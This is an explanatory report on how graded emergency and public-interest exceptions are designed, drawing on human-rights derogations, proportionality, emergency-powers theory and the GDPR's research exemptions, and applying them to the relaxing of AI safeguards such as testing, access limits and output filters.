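# Graded Public Interest Exceptions and the Relaxing of AI Safeguards

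## What a graded exception is and how it is put together

A graded exception is a rule that loosens a protection in steps. Each step allows more than the one before, requires a stronger public need and has its own conditions. Data protection law, medicines law and human rights treaties all contain exceptions built at least partly in this way, and laws on artificial intelligence (AI) now contain some too. In AI, the protections are safeguards, meaning any requirements or technical measures meant to keep an AI system from causing harm, such as testing before release, limits on use, or filters on outputs. A government or a company may want to relax a safeguard when it claims an urgent need, for example during an epidemic or a cyberattack. The exception's design largely determines whether a safeguard could be relaxed in steps without the steps becoming a way around the rules.

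### The seven parts of an exception

In a hypothetical city, a flood closes half the hospital beds. One hospital has a new ward, complete and equipped, but its final fire inspection is three weeks away. The law forbids opening a ward before that inspection, with a seven-part exception for disasters.

- Trigger: the fact that someone must show, or merely assert, before using the exception. Here it is a declared disaster together with a shortage of beds.
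- Decider: whoever rules that the trigger is present. Here it is the city's fire chief and not the hospital's director.
- Scope: what the exception relaxes. The ward may open before the inspection.
- Floor: the protections that no exception may remove, whatever the need. The alarms must work and the exits must stay unlocked.
- Duration: thirty days, after which the permission lapses unless the fire chief renews it. An end date of this sort is called a sunset.
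- Reporting: the hospital must tell the health ministry within a day and give its reasons.
- After-the-fact review: when the flood is over, an independent panel checks whether beds really were short, and can fine the hospital if they were not.

The exception becomes graded once the law adds steps. If the city has lost a tenth of its beds, the ward may take day patients only. If it has lost half, patients may stay overnight as long as a fire watch patrols the corridors. The floor of minimum safeguards is the same at both steps.

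The parts depend on one another. A vague trigger does less damage when the decider is independent, and a thirty-day limit offers little protection if the hospital's director can renew it alone. A part can also be removed while the power remains. The UK's 2018 sanctions law let ministers freeze a person's assets and originally required them to review each freeze every three years. Parliament repealed that duty, along with many of the ministers' duties to report to it, less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, as the UK Supreme Court recounted in *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025).

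### Exemption, derogation, carve-out and waiver

Four types of exception recur in legislation. An exemption is a standing release from some duties for a named purpose, and it doesn't require an emergency. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has one for scientific research. A derogation is a temporary, authorised departure from a rule that otherwise still applies, like the flood rule above. A carve-out places a whole field outside a law, as if the fire code did not cover military hospitals. A waiver is an official's decision to set aside a named requirement in a particular case, such as excusing one ward from a rule on door widths.

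Their usual forms differ as follows.

| Part | Exemption | Derogation | Carve-out | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A named purpose | An emergency or other exceptional need | Belonging to the field | Circumstances of one case |
| Decider | Often the user | A public authority | Often the body active in the field | An official |
| Scope | Some duties | Some duties, as far as the need requires | The whole law | One named requirement |
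| Floor | The remaining duties | Usually explicit | None in that law | The limits of the official's power |
| Duration | Standing | Temporary | Standing | Varies |
| Reporting | Often none | Notice with reasons | None in that law | Varies |
| After-the-fact review | Ordinary enforcement | A court, legislature or treaty body | None in that law | Varies |

A law that contains a carve-out sets no conditions of its own on the exempted field, though a constitution or another statute may still apply there.

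Waivers are the least predictable of the four. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on agency procedure, urged agencies to set standards for granting waivers, treat similar applicants alike, announce how long each waiver lasts (which may be indefinitely) and publish written reasons. ACUS's *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) also advises an agency that keeps granting similar waivers to consider revising the rule. A waiver can be lawful without meeting all of these recommendations.

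Names such as "waiver" and "exemption" are a poor guide to what a statute contains. ACUS found that American agencies use these terms in various senses, and its own definitions depend on whether Congress granted the power expressly or by implication. Checking which of the seven parts a statute contains is safer than relying on the name.

### Relaxing the procedure or the substance

In the flooded city, the new ward has sprinklers and alarms, and the fire chief lets it open before an inspector has confirmed that they meet the code. This exception relaxes a procedure by letting proof of safety come later. If the chief let the hospital open a ward with no sprinklers, the exception would relax the substance, because it would remove the safety requirement.

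Procedural and substantive exceptions carry different risks. A procedural exception harms patients only if the ward has a defect that the inspection would have caught, and the late inspection can still catch it. Under a substantive exception, the hazard is known and lasts as long as the exception does. Article 46 of the EU AI Act creates a procedural exception by letting an authority allow a high-risk system into use before its conformity assessment is complete.

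The distinction holds only if the proof arrives. A ward that has run for two years on a postponed inspection is in practice exempt from it. A procedural exception therefore needs a firm deadline for the missing proof and a consequence for failing to produce it.

### The model in human rights law

Human rights treaties contain the most developed version of this pattern. Article 4 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) permits a state to derogate from some of its obligations during a "public emergency which threatens the life of the nation". The state must officially proclaim the emergency. Its measures may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion, and may not conflict with its other duties under international law. It must immediately tell the other parties to the treaty,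 through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has derogated from and why, and tell them again when the derogation ends.

Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights grew out of an early draft of the same clause. Its trigger is nearly identical, but its floor contains fewer rights. Article 15 protects the right to life (except for deaths from lawful acts of war) and the bans on torture, slavery and retroactive punishment. The Covenant's floor also includes freedom of religion and conscience, everyone's legal status as a person, and a ban on imprisonment for unpaid contractual debts.

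Both clauses are weaker on who decides and how long the exception lasts. The government that wants the exception is the first to judge whether an emergency exists. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), the Court gives governments a "wide margin of appreciation" on this point, meaning considerable but not unlimited latitude. In 1969 the European Commission of Human Rights rejected the emergency claimed by Greece's military government after its coup, and in 2021 the Court rejected Armenia's claim that demonstrations in Yerevan threatened the life of the nation.

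Neither clause sets an end date. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001), an interpretation by the body that monitors the Covenant, states that derogations must be exceptional and temporary. The European Court's factsheet, *Derogation in time of emergency* (2022), also calls them temporary. Yet the Court's case law has never explicitly required the emergency itself to be temporary, and the Court accepted for many years that one existed in Northern Ireland. The Committee also complained that states had sometimes failed to give notice, and that it had learned of some emergencies only while examining a state's report.

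A group of lawyers tried to close such gaps in 1984. The American Association for the International Commission of Jurists' *Siracusa Principles* came out of a meeting of 31 experts in international law at Siracusa, Italy. The Association convened it because governments were using emergencies and national security as pretexts for repression. The Principles are the experts' reading of the Covenant and not a treaty. The text published as the UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985) fills in several parts that Article 4 leaves thin:

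- The state must lay down the procedure for declaring an emergency before one occurs, and bears the burden of justifying its actions.
- Economic difficulties alone do not count as a trigger, and neither does mere apprehension of a potential danger.
- The national authorities' judgment of what the situation requires is not conclusive.
- The legislature must review the need for the measures promptly and periodically.
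- Afterwards the state must restore all rights in full, correct injustices and compensate those who suffered them.

The Principles follow the Covenant in treating rights in three grades. The first covers rights, including movement, expression and assembly, that a state may restrict by law at any time if this is necessary for a listed aim such as public health or national security. The second covers guarantees that the state may suspend only in an emergency, including some of those on arrest and trial. The third, the floor, covers rights that the state may not suspend even when the life of the nation is at stake.

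Under the Principles, a state may not go straight to suspension, because suspension is not "strictly required" if ordinary limits would deal with the threat. The Human Rights Committee applied this to natural catastrophes, violent demonstrations and major industrial accidents, where it considered limits on movement and assembly generally sufficient. The legal scholar Greene (2020), writing at the start of the COVID-19 lockdowns, argued instead that governments should formally derogate, because exceptional powers exercised under ordinary rules risk becoming normal. A graded exception has to keep emergency powers small, as the Committee's approach does, and also visible, as Greene's does, which probably means that even its lower steps need notice and an end date.

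The grades also do not form a simple ranking. Under the Covenant, a state may never suspend freedom of religion, but it may place ordinary limits on religious practice, for instance to protect public health. The Committee explained that whether a state may limit a right is a separate matter from whether it may suspend it. The Committee also gave two different reasons why a right cannot be suspended: the ban on torture is too fundamental, and no emergency could make it necessary to lift the ban on imprisonment for debt. Some procedures that protect these rights cannot be suspended either. For example, a trial that could end in a death sentence must meet every fair-trial guarantee in the Covenant, even in an emergency.

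### The proportionality test

Ordinary limits and emergency measures both have to be proportionate. Judges in many countries decide this with a test of German origin. Stone Sweet and Mathews (2008), in *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism*, traced its spread to almost every effective system of constitutional justice by the end of the 1990s, with the United States a partial exception. In its full form the test has four steps, and a measure that fails any of them is unlawful. Applied to the early opening of the ward, they run:

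1. Legitimate aim. Is the aim one that the law accepts, and important enough? Treating flood victims is.
2. Suitability. Does the measure serve the aim? It does not if the hospital has no nurses to staff the ward.
3. Necessity. Would something less intrusive achieve the same? If an inspector could come tomorrow, the exception fails here.
4. Balance. Does the gain outweigh the cost? The court sets the extra beds against the risk of fire among patients who cannot walk.

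Some courts, including those of the EU, usually leave out the first step.

The test is graded because the importance of the aim affects the later steps. In *Shvidler* the UK Supreme Court upheld a worldwide freeze on the assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman, as part of the pressure on Russia over Ukraine. The majority held that a vital national aim may justify a measure less directly connected to it. They also gave ministers wide latitude in judging the public interest.

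In his dissent, Lord Leggatt found no rational connection between freezing Shvidler's assets and the war. He also wrote that judges abdicate their responsibility if they defer to the government's view that it has struck a fair balance. In his view, public benefit and a wrong to an individual cannot be measured on the same scale, so a larger benefit cannot simply justify a larger wrong. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court's judgment in Shvidler* (2025), a legal commentary, considered his criticism of deference partly unfair, since the majority had made its own assessment while giving weight to the ministers' views. The disagreement matters for any tiered rule, because if a greater need relaxes the test, the party claiming the need has a reason to overstate it. Much then depends on how closely someone else checks the claim.

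### AI safeguards at four levels

Safeguards on AI apply to the model's behaviour, to access, to the developer's testing, and to what governments require.

Behaviour is what the model does with a request. When the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had the system pass certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Access is who may use a model. Anthropic offered another model, Claude Mythos 5, only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Testing is what the developer checks before release, such as whether the model could help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. Government requirements include the EU AI Act's conformity assessment, which shows that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before anyone sells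 or uses it.

A developer can loosen one level and tighten another. Anthropic, for example, lifted some of the behavioural safeguards on Mythos 5 for its restricted group of users, an arrangement known as vetted access. Skipping a test is a procedural relaxation, after which nobody yet knows whether the model is harmless, whereas removing a filter that blocks instructions for a weapon is substantive from the first day. Some relaxations are also hard to end on time, because a company can close a user's account but cannot recall a model it has published for anyone to download.

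### What the evidence can show

Theory can explain why people who claim an emergency may escape the rules meant to bind them, but it can't show how often this happens. Legal texts show which of the seven parts lawmakers wrote down, but finding out whether officials respect those parts requires other evidence. Court rulings show how judges treat a claimed need, but many disputes never reach court. Case histories, such as the emergency approval of medicines in the COVID-19 pandemic, follow officials' decisions under real pressure, though each crisis has features that may not recur. Counts and audits can measure how often governments use exceptions and how long they keep them, but they leave out anything that nobody recorded. AI rules and company policies already in use are the most directly relevant to AI safeguards, but they have only a few years of history.

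## Theory: can rules bind those who claim an emergency?

Legal theorists have argued for about a century over whether law can constrain officials in a crisis, and whether it should. Loevy, in *An Introduction to the Theory of Crisis Containment*, calls this the background question of the whole debate. Most of the theorists had war, rebellion or terrorism in mind, and they worried most about detention without trial. Their arguments carry over to safety rules because in both cases whoever wants the exception usually knows more about the danger than anyone who could check the claim, and there is little time to check it.

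### Whether a rule can foresee the emergency

In *Political Theology*, the German jurist Schmitt (1922) argued that law cannot bind those who claim an emergency. He was writing in the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, and later joined the Nazi party. In his view, legal rules presuppose normal conditions, and nobody can list beforehand all the ways those conditions might break down, so no rule can define the emergency or fix the response to it. Somebody has to decide both, and for Schmitt that person is the true sovereign, whatever the constitution provides.

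One answer is that a rule can govern an emergency that nobody foresaw. The flood rule for the hospital ward would work just as well after an earthquake, because most of it concerns who decides, for how long, and who checks afterwards. The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter gave this answer in 1948. He modelled his eleven criteria for lawful emergency government on the Roman Republic, where the senate proposed a dictator, the consuls appointed him, and he held power for at most six months. One criterion was that the people who will hold the emergency powers may not declare the emergency themselves.

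Schmitt's side can reply that the clauses on emergencies are part of the constitution, so a ruler who may suspend the constitution can suspend them too. The legal philosopher Dyzenhaus sets out this reply at length in *The Constitution of Law* (2006). Rossiter's own leading example, Abraham Lincoln in the American Civil War, broke the criterion on who decides, and Rossiter conceded that Lincoln had appointed himself.

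The rejoinder is hard to answer when the state is in danger and one person commands the army. It is much weaker when a ministry or a company wants to skip a safety test, because the courts, the legislature and the police still function. Schmitt extended his claim to smaller emergencies, which he regarded as local versions of a national one, but a local emergency seldom lets anyone ignore every other institution.

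### Breaking the law openly

*Chaos and Rules*, by the legal scholar Gross (2003), accepts part of Schmitt's description but rejects his conclusion. Gross considers it naive or hypocritical to insist that ordinary law applies unchanged in a grave crisis, since governments will take extraordinary measures anyway. He thinks writing exceptions into the law is no better, because the exceptions remain after the crisis ends. In 1974, US Senate investigators found nearly 470 emergency-power laws still in force.

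Gross would keep the rule absolute and leave officials to break it when they believe they must, provided they admit it publicly. The public then decides whether to ratify what they did. Legislators can pass an act of indemnity, prosecutors can decline to charge, juries can acquit, and voters can re-elect them. If their actions are not ratified, the officials may lose their posts, pay damages or stand trial.

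Gross's historical example is George Little, an American naval captain who seized a ship on presidential orders that went beyond what Congress had authorised. The Supreme Court held him personally liable in 1804, and Congress reimbursed him in 1807. The seizure remained illegal, and Little could not have known beforehand that Congress would pay. Gross relies on this uncertainty to deter officials from breaking the law unless the stakes seem high enough to justify the personal risk.

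Dyzenhaus objects that officials will learn, correctly, to expect forgiveness. An indemnity that everyone can predict differs little from unlimited permission granted in advance. Gross's own evidence gives the objection some support, since he reports that the US government almost always pays when its officials are personally liable for violating constitutional rights. He replies that this practice may deserve criticism but does not undermine the logic of personal liability, and that having to give reasons in public restrains officials even when they expect to be forgiven.

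An older objection is that breaking a law for good reasons sets a precedent for breaking it for bad ones. *The Ethics of Emergency*, a chapter on terrorism and the rule of law, opens with Machiavelli's warning that people who get used to breaking laws for good ends will soon break them for bad ones on the same pretext. Gross thinks openly breaking a rule damages it less than constantly bending it, which may be right if the breaches stay rare.

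The weakest point of Gross's proposal is probably its reliance on candour. He himself expects that police who tortured a suspect to find a bomb would deny it or call it legal. Compared with the flood rule, his proposal drops the authorised exception, with its trigger and sunset, and relies entirely on reporting and after-the-fact review. That works only if someone other than the rule-breaker can discover the breach.

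### Majorities that rise with time

In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) proposes a lawful emergency exception that becomes steadily harder to keep. Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, was writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and feared a cycle in which every attack produces repressive laws that outlast the panic. Under his scheme, the government could detain suspects for a short time on less evidence than the law normally requires. An actual major attack would trigger the emergency, which would lapse at the end of each stage unless the legislature renewed it.

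| Stage of the emergency | Approval needed | Votes that can block it in a chamber of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First week, or two weeks if the legislature is not sitting | The executive alone | None |
| Next two to three months | Simple majority | 50 |
| Next two months | 60 per cent | 41 |
| Next two months | 70 per cent | 31 |
| Every later period of two months | 80 per cent | 21 |

Ackerman gives several reasons for raising the required majority with each vote instead of repeating the same vote. Detention for a year does more damage than detention for a week, so it needs more justification. A governing party can use an emergency to win elections, and a small minority should be able to stop that. A president who knows the later votes will be difficult has a reason to use the powers sparingly from the start. Legislators who value civil liberties can vote for the emergency at first, when opposing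 it would be futile and politically damaging, and withdraw their support once the public is calmer.

The scheme depends on legislators having information that the government will want to withhold because it needs their votes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties the majority on the oversight committees, with immediate access to all documents. The opposition would nominate three candidates for chair, and the governing party would pick one. After the emergency, an opposition-controlled inquest would have to publish a report within a year. To stop the government from resetting the required majority by letting an emergency lapse and declaring a new one, Ackerman would at first require the same high majority for the new declaration and lower it only as time passes.

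He was not attached to the figures, and wrote in The American Prospect that he had "no stake in these particular details". The general idea already had a precedent in South Africa, which, as he pointed out in New Statesman, requires a 60 per cent vote in parliament every three months to renew an emergency.

The flood rule allows wider permissions as the need grows, while Ackerman's scheme leaves the powers unchanged but requires increasing support to keep them. A graded exception could use the first approach to limit its scope and the second to limit its duration.

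*The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge, 2004) criticizes Ackerman for leaving the content of the emergency powers to improvisation. Sometimes he seems to mean only detention, and sometimes an open-ended list of measures. Tribe and Gudridge also see a dilemma in the design. If the emergency regime permits nothing that the ordinary constitution forbids, it adds nothing, and if it does permit such things, the country gives up a system of rights that generations of lawyers worked out through hard cases. Finally, they fear that separating an emergency from ordinary law would weaken the memory of what the government did and how it justified it, which later courts need as much as the record of rights upheld. They would rather work within ordinary constitutional law, and they point to what judges managed in India in the 1970s and in American security cases during the Cold War.

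In *This Is Not a War*, Ackerman (2004) concedes that his critics are right to be sceptical but thinks they ask too much of judges. He argues that courts may protect individuals but won't stop a president from declaring a "war" on terrorism, and the Supreme Court refused every case that challenged the constitutionality of the Vietnam War. A war against terrorism in general has no surrender or treaty to end it, and the same problem would arise if someone claimed that a race to build AI was an emergency. A formal state of emergency with an end date at least gives a president another way to respond.

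Ackerman's reply makes a fair case for a legal category with a time limit. It mostly doesn't answer the complaint about scope, because requiring a rising majority limits how long a government may use its powers but does little to limit what those powers are. Dyzenhaus also raises a problem of enforcement. Ackerman designed his scheme around the courts' poor record in emergencies, yet he needs a court to object if a president ignores the vote. He expects such a ruling to make the public hesitate, which is a modest but perhaps realistic hope.

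### Leaving the judgement to the executive

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), draw the opposite lesson from the courts' weakness. They start from the premise that beyond a certain point a country can gain security only by giving up some liberty, and somebody has to choose the balance. According to a review by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, they argue that in a crisis executives are no more prone to mistakes than at other times, while courts are more likely to strike the wrong balance. They conclude that judges should defer to the executive and uphold a measure if the government has any rational basis for it.

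The Brennan Center doubts that a model of rational actors fits the confusion of real government. Cass Sunstein, whose views Dyzenhaus discusses, gives more specific reasons for doubt. He argues that discussion inside an executive tends to reinforce what its members already think, and that a government faces little political backlash for going too far when its measures burden a small group. Posner and Vermeule can answer that an executive's mistakes don't prove that judges would do better. They contend that, on average, intervention by courts or legislators is unlikely to improve the outcome.

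That answer has some weight where a judge would have to replace a security service's assessment with his own, but less against checks that require no special knowledge. Sunstein accepts that courts lack the information to second-guess the balance between security and liberty, but he would still have them insist on clear authorisation from the legislature and some kind of hearing. An end date and a duty to publish reasons also require no special knowledge. The case for deference also assumes a public official with secret information and a duty to the public. A company that asks to skip a test may have the information, but it stands to profit if the request is granted.

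### Exceptions that only look lawful

Dyzenhaus argues that a weak check can be worse than none. He distinguishes legal "black holes", where the law places no limits on the government, from "grey holes", where limits exist but are too weak to stop the government from doing as it likes. He considers grey holes more dangerous because they let a government claim to be acting under the rule of law. In this report's terms, a carve-out can create a black hole, and a derogation is a grey hole if its reviewers approve everything.

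Dyzenhaus's evidence includes a British case from the Second World War. A regulation allowed a minister to detain anyone he had "reasonable cause to believe" was of hostile origins or associations. In *Liversidge v Anderson* (1942), the majority of the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that the minister's own belief was enough, so he only had to assert grounds that he should have had to show. South Africa's highest court followed the same reasoning in the 1960s, when it refused to order that Albie Sachs, an opponent of apartheid whom the police were holding for interrogation, be given reading and writing materials. Dyzenhaus argues that this decision encouraged the security forces to believe that they could mistreat detainees with impunity.

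He wants legislatures to write emergency statutes that judges can enforce, and judges to admit publicly when a statute prevents them from doing their job. But he himself calls the judicial record at worst dismal and at best ambiguous. He argues that the record shows what most judges did, and that dissenters such as Lord Atkin in *Liversidge* found enough support in the same law to decide the other way. The dissents establish that real review is possible but not that it is likely, and his approach also needs a legislature willing to cooperate.

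Dyzenhaus may also overstate the case against grey holes. A poor hearing can still be better for a detainee than no hearing, and a later court may strengthen it. But his warning applies to any system in which outsiders take the existence of a review as proof that the reviewed claims are sound.

### A simple model of urgency claims

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. An authority receives requests to relax a safeguard because of an emergency, and it can't observe directly whether the emergency is real. In any month a real emergency occurs with probability q, and someone always claims it. In a month without one, someone makes a false claim with probability f. The chance that a given claim is true is then:

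q / (q + (1 − q)f)

Relaxing the safeguard brings a net gain B if the claim is true and a net loss H if it is false. It pays on average only if the chance that the claim is true exceeds this threshold:

H / (B + H)

Suppose q is 0.05, B is 1 and H is 2, which puts the threshold at 0.67. Over 1,000 months, about 50 will have a real emergency and 950 will not. If f is 0.2, claimants make 190 false claims alongside the 50 true ones, so a claim has a 0.21 chance of being true and the authority should refuse. If f is 0.02, there are 19 false claims, the chance rises to 0.72, and the authority should grant the request. The break-even point is 25 false claims, because 25 losses of 2 cancel 50 gains of 1.

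Emergencies are equally common and equally serious in both cases, but fewer people without an emergency claim to have one. Penalties and review therefore help honest claimants, because the authority can believe true claims when there are fewer false ones. A false claimant has a reason to stop only when the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the gain from the relaxation. If reviewers catch one false claim in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain.

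Penalties can also backfire by deterring honest claimants, who always come forward in the model. If fear of punishment silenced half of them and the 19 false claims continued, only 25 of the 44 claims would be true (a probability of 0.57), and the authority would have to refuse them all. Penalties should therefore apply to claims that were dishonest or reckless when made, not to every emergency that turned out milder than it looked.

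The arithmetic also applies to Dyzenhaus's grey hole. Suppose the authority believes that f is 0.02 because a review panel exists, but the panel approves everything and f is really 0.2. The authority grants all 240 claims, expecting a net gain of 12 (50 minus 38), but suffers a net loss of 330 (50 minus 380).

The threshold also rises with the possible harm. With B still at 1, it is 0.33 when H is 0.5, 0.67 when H is 2, and 0.9 when H is 9. A claim with a 0.72 chance of being true would therefore justify the first two relaxations but not the third. The basic case for tiers is that the same evidence of urgency may justify a small relaxation but not a large one, so each step should require stronger proof than the step below it. The threshold depends on the ratio of harm to benefit, so a wider relaxation that doubled both B and H would leave it unchanged.

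When the harm is very large and irreversible, the threshold approaches 1. If H is 1,000 and B is 1, the threshold is 0.999, and the authority could tolerate at most one false claim in 19,000 emergency-free months, or nearly 1,600 years. No track record could show that claimants were that honest, so the authority might as well refuse all such requests in advance. This is the argument for a floor. A fixed refusal also spares officials from having to judge the most dangerous requests under the greatest pressure.

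A claimant can weaken the case for the floor by claiming a larger benefit, B. If the claimed benefit rises to 500, the threshold falls back to 0.67, even with H at 1,000. The authority therefore needs its own estimate of the benefit, as well as of whether the claim is true. If the benefit really were that large, the model alone would not justify an absolute prohibition. Defending the floor would then require either distrust of such estimates or a moral objection to such trade-offs, like Lord Leggatt's in *Shvidler*.

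The model leaves out the value of waiting. An authority that refuses to relax a safeguard today can still relax it next week if better evidence arrives, whereas relaxing it now may cause irreversible harm. This strengthens the case for caution, but people may die if the authority waits a week during a real epidemic. One way to address both risks is to allow a limited relaxation for a short period and require stronger proof before renewing it, which resembles Ackerman's opening stage.

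### What theory cannot settle

Theory can't supply f. Posner and Vermeule trust executives more than Ackerman does, and much of their disagreement is about how often governments claim emergencies that aren't real or exaggerate those that are. It also can't establish whether reviewers do their job. Gross relies on a public that will sometimes punish, Ackerman on an opposition party that will investigate, and Dyzenhaus on judges who will rule against a frightened government. Each explains why these reviewers might act, but whether they do varies between countries and has to be learned from each country's records. Statistical studies of emergency powers can help estimate how often governments use them, but counting false claims is harder, because a false claim that no reviewer caught looks the same in the records as a true one.

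## The GDPR's exemptions for research and public interest

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, relaxes its rules depending on why an organisation uses personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, might be a hospital that keeps patient records. It must normally collect data for a stated purpose, use the data only for that purpose or a compatible one, and delete the data when it no longer needs it. For scientific research, the GDPR relaxes the limits on reuse and storage, along with some of the rights people have over their data.

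### Reuse, storage and individual rights

A controller must ordinarily apply a compatibility test before reusing data for a new purpose, unless the person consents or a specific law allows the reuse. The controller considers how close the two purposes are, how it obtained the data, how sensitive the data is, how the reuse could affect the people concerned, and what safeguards exist. Under Article 5(1)(b), scientific research is presumed to be compatible with the original purpose.

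The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, takes this to mean that researchers can skip the compatibility test. Its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) give the example of an institute that collects public social media posts to study a dialect and later wants to use them to build a spelling app for a second research project. The institute may do so without the test.

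The institute still needs a lawful basis for the second project, such as consent, a public task or a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. If it originally relied on consent to a narrower study, it will need new consent or another basis. The presumption doesn't apply in reverse, so a company that collected data for research has to apply the test before using it for marketing.

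Article 5(1)(e) lets controllers keep data for longer, with no maximum period, if they will use it solely for research, archiving or statistics. However, the EDPB would not accept storage for "research" in general. The controller must name at least an area of research, explain how it expects to use the data, and regularly review whether it still needs to keep it.

The GDPR limits several individual rights as well:

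- Under Article 14(5)(b), a controller that obtained data from someone else need not inform each person if this would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research.
- Under Article 17(3)(d), it may refuse to erase data if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it.
- Under Article 21(6), it may refuse an objection if the research is necessary for a public-interest task.
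- Under Article 89(2), EU or national law may also limit the rights to see data, correct it, restrict its use or object, if exercising them would seriously impair the research.

The EDPB's short guide for organisations, *Scientific research* (2026), illustrates the limit on the right to erasure with an institute's study of how an open-source program developed. A developer who has changed their first name asks the institute to remove the old one from the historical record. The institute may refuse because altering the record would defeat the study. The EDPB adds that controllers must interpret the limits on the rights to erasure and objection narrowly and case by case.

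In return, Article 89(1) requires safeguards, above all to keep the use of personal data to a minimum. Researchers must use data that no longer identifies anyone if that is enough for their study. Otherwise they should, where possible, pseudonymise the data by replacing names with codes and storing the key separately. In the EDPB's reading, they may use directly identifying data only where strictly necessary and proportionate. Depending on the risk, they may also need ethical oversight, confidentiality agreements or a secure computing environment. In one EDPB example, which is much like vetted access to an AI model, an education agency lets approved researchers analyse pupils' coded records remotely but not download them.

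### Sensitive data and the rising public interest

Article 9 prohibits the use of sensitive data, including data on health, genetics, religion and political opinions, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Three of them cover public purposes: substantial public interest (Article 9(2)(g)), public health (9(2)(i)), and research, archiving or statistics (9(2)(j)). The controller can't invoke any of these three on its own authority, because each needs a basis in EU or national law. Without such a law, a researcher has to use another exception, such as explicit consent.

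The wording becomes more demanding as the law permits more, and so do most of the conditions.

| Wording | What it permits | What the law must provide |
|---|---|---|
| "Public interest" (Article 6(1)(e)) | Use of ordinary personal data for a public task | A legal basis proportionate to its aim |
| "Public interest in the area of public health" (Article 9(2)(i)) | Use of sensitive data to protect public health | Specific safeguards, particularly professional secrecy |
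| "Substantial public interest" (Article 9(2)(g)) | Use of sensitive data for other aims of sufficient weight | Proportionality, specific safeguards and respect for the essence of data protection |
| "Important objectives of general public interest" (Article 23(1)(e)) | Restrictions on people's rights and on the matching duties of controllers | Necessity, proportionality, respect for the essence of fundamental rights, and specific provisions on scope and safeguards |

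The GDPR doesn't define "substantial" or "important", so no measurable threshold separates the rows. The research gateway is also hard to place in the table. It has the same conditions as the gateway for substantial public interest, but nobody has to show that a particular study is of substantial interest, because the law treats research as valuable enough in itself.

Article 23 is the widest of these provisions. It lets the EU or a member state pass legislation restricting most individual rights, including the right to be told of a serious data breach. The legislation must serve one of ten aims, such as national security, crime prevention, public health or the enforcement of civil claims. Where relevant, it must also specify eight matters, which include the categories of data, the scope of the restriction, the storage period and the safeguards against abuse, but not an end date for the restriction.

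### What counts as scientific research

The research exemption depends on a term that the GDPR's binding articles leave undefined. Recital 159, part of the law's explanatory preamble, calls for a broad reading that includes technological development and privately funded research. In its guidelines, the EDPB accepts the broad reading but insists that the work must be genuinely scientific. It proposes six factors:

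1. Method: the work is systematic, with a hypothesis or, at an early stage, a stated objective.
2. Ethics: it follows the ethical standards of its field.
3. Verifiability: others can criticise the methods and conclusions, normally through peer review, and the researchers share their results, subject to legitimate limits such as trade secrets.
4. Independence: qualified researchers choose their own questions and methods and are free to publish.
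5. Objective: the work aims to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing, though it may also serve a commercial interest.
6. Contribution: it could add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in a new way.

Work that meets all six factors is presumed to be research. If it meets fewer, the controller has to justify calling it research, which becomes easier the more factors it meets.

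Companies can qualify for the research exemptions. In the EDPB's examples, a drug company's clinical trial qualifies, but a retailer's analysis of its customers for marketing does not. An AI start-up that studies bias in generative models also qualifies, and it may use the results commercially. In that example, however, a university supplies qualified researchers and an ethics board, and the partners publish a peer-reviewed paper.

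A company that trains its next model on users' conversations and publishes only a partial technical report would be a harder case. The work might be systematic and new, but its independence and verifiability would be doubtful. The EDPB's examples don't settle this case.

*Response by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership* (2026) sets out industry's main objections. The Centre (CIPL) is a think tank within the law firm Hunton, with funding from more than 80 companies. It welcomed the inclusion of commercial research but argued that the six factors narrow a concept lawmakers had deliberately kept broad. Peer review, publication and independence don't appear in the EU's legal definitions of research, and CIPL feared that regulators would come to treat all six factors as compulsory. It also wanted the EDPB to confirm that AI research counts when its hypotheses change during the work, and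 to accept patents, industry benchmarks and conference talks as ways of making results verifiable.

CIPL's point about the examples is fair, since none shows a company's own researchers passing the whole test on an AI project without a university. Its request on independence is riskier. CIPL describes developing proprietary models as a legitimate part of a company's product plans. If work that follows those plans counts as independent research, the exemption would cover nearly all of an AI company's development.

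The consultation on the guidelines closed on 25 June 2026, and no final version appears to have followed by early December.

### The Digital Omnibus

Lawmakers may settle the definition before the EDPB does. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that would define scientific research in the GDPR itself. According to the proposed text quoted in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026), research would have to add to knowledge or apply it in novel ways, aim at society's general knowledge and wellbeing, and meet the ethical standards of its field. It could also support innovation and serve a commercial interest.

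These conditions correspond to the EDPB's factors on contribution, objective and ethics. They leave out method, verifiability and independence, which are probably the easiest for an outsider to check. An outsider can see whether a company has published its results, but may have only the company's word that it intends to benefit society.

The proposal would also state explicitly that reusing data for research is compatible with the original purpose, though this would make little practical difference if the EDPB's reading of the present law is correct. It would extend the exception for disproportionate effort to the information researchers must give people when collecting data directly from them.

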